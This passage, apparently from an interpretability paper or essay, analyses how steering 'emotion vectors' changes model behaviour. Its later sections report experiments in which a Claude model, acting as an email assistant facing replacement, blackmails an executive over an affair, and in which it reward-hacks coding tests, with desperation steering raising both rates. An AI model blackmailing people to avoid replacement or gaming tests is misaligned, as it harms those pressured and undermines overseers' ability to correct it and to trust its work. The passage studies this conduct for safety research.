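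The model explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered runs, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, or 3.8% of all steered runs. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 runs without steering. These figures exclude any recovery that a model doesn't announce.

A similar recovery does not necessarily show that a model has competing values. Suppose a model steered with the "loving" vector begins by praising the painter's prophetic gift, then stops, apologises and says that the matches are probably coincidental. This might look like honesty, but the model may simply be continuing the text in a way that fits the question. A model can also return to the topic of probability after discussing body positions, and it doesn't need a value opposed to body positions to do so.

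McKenzie and colleagues tested whether restarts depend on the steering itself by giving an unsteered copy of the model the opening of a steered answer and letting it continue. The unsteered copy restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Reading the irrelevant text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without the model having to detect that someone has altered its activity.

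The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. Steered continuations scored an average of 8.7 for relevance to the question without any opening text and 30.4 after a relevant opening from an unsteered answer, while the text that naturally followed a restart averaged 54.5. So relevant text helps the model stay on the subject, but something about the correction helps more, perhaps its wording or some change in the model's internal activity.

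In the same study, the researchers found 26 learned features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while the quality of first attempts stayed about the same. Doing the same to random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful recoveries. This is good evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still occurred with the features set to zero. Only about half of the features were more active on the mismatched answers, so the researchers avoid calling them detectors of irrelevant text.

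### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The strongest combined evidence about emotion vectors comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments on misconduct. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered runs, but the released version rarely does.

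The researchers tracked the "desperate" vector in unsteered transcripts. It was active when the model read desperate emails from other characters. It then became strongly active as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail, and returned to its usual level when the model went back to routine emails. The vector thus responds to desperation in general, not only to that of the character the model is playing.

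They also steered with this vector and with a "calm" one, at a dose of 0.05. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail.

| Vector | Suppressed | No steering | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

The results were similar for cheating on programming tasks. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but the requirements were too strict for any honest solution. It could pass only by exploiting a peculiarity of the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In an unsteered transcript, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active once a cheating solution had passed. Increasing the steering strength of this vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase for the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

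In some of the runs steered towards desperation, the model reasoned calmly and methodically but still cheated. This makes it less likely that the vector works only by making the model write desperate words and then act in keeping with them.

Two other vectors had less predictable effects on blackmail. Moderate steering toward "angry" increased it, but under stronger steering the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage, so the blackmail rate fell although the model's conduct was no better. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model became less hesitant. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, so if the vectors affected blackmail only through an emotion's pleasantness, suppressing either one should have changed the blackmail rate in the same direction. In the experiment on preferences between activities, by contrast,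 pleasantness alone could explain most of the pattern.

These results only partly meet the three requirements for necessity. The transcripts show that the "desperate" vector is active in unsteered cases of misconduct, at the moments when we would expect it to matter. Most steering studies can't provide this evidence. But a rise before blackmail doesn't show that the activity predicts the choice, because the vector might rise just as much in the 78% of runs without blackmail. Testing this requires comparing the vector's activity in runs with and without blackmail, at a point before the model has made its decision.

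The suppression result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Subtracting a fixed vector lowers the unit's activity by the same amount even if there was none to remove. Steering toward desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, an increase of about 2.2 in log-odds. If steering adds a constant to the log-odds, subtracting the same amount of the vector should lower them by 2.2, giving a blackmail rate of about 3%. The observed 0% is close to this, so it could occur even if the model's natural desperation had no influence on its choice. The "calm" vector adds less independent evidence than an unrelated vector would, because calm and desperation may lie partly at opposite ends of one direction.

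A more direct test would hold activity along the "desperate" vector at the average level it has during routine emails, and leave the rest of the model's activity alone. If the blackmail rate then fell well below 22%, the natural rise must have contributed to the misconduct. If the rate stayed the same, the rise might be a by-product, or other units might have compensated for its absence.

Even without this test, the "desperate" direction plausibly affects conduct in unsteered runs. It is active at the right times, it affects two quite different kinds of misconduct, and changing it has a large effect at half the dose used in the painting case. This finding would matter to anyone trying to prevent misconduct, but it would not amount to finding a value. A man who steals food because he is desperate need not see anything good in theft. His desperation makes him more willing to do whatever might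 get him out of trouble.

Researchers could check whether the vector has a similar role by giving the email assistant an honest way to avoid replacement, such as appealing to another executive. If amplifying "desperate" made the model more likely to appeal when an appeal could work, and more likely to blackmail when only blackmail could, the vector would represent something like urgency to avoid replacement rather than a preference for blackmail. To show that this urgency competes with concern for the blackmailed executive, researchers would also have to vary how much blackmail would harm him and find that the unsteered model's choices depend on both the urgency and the harm.
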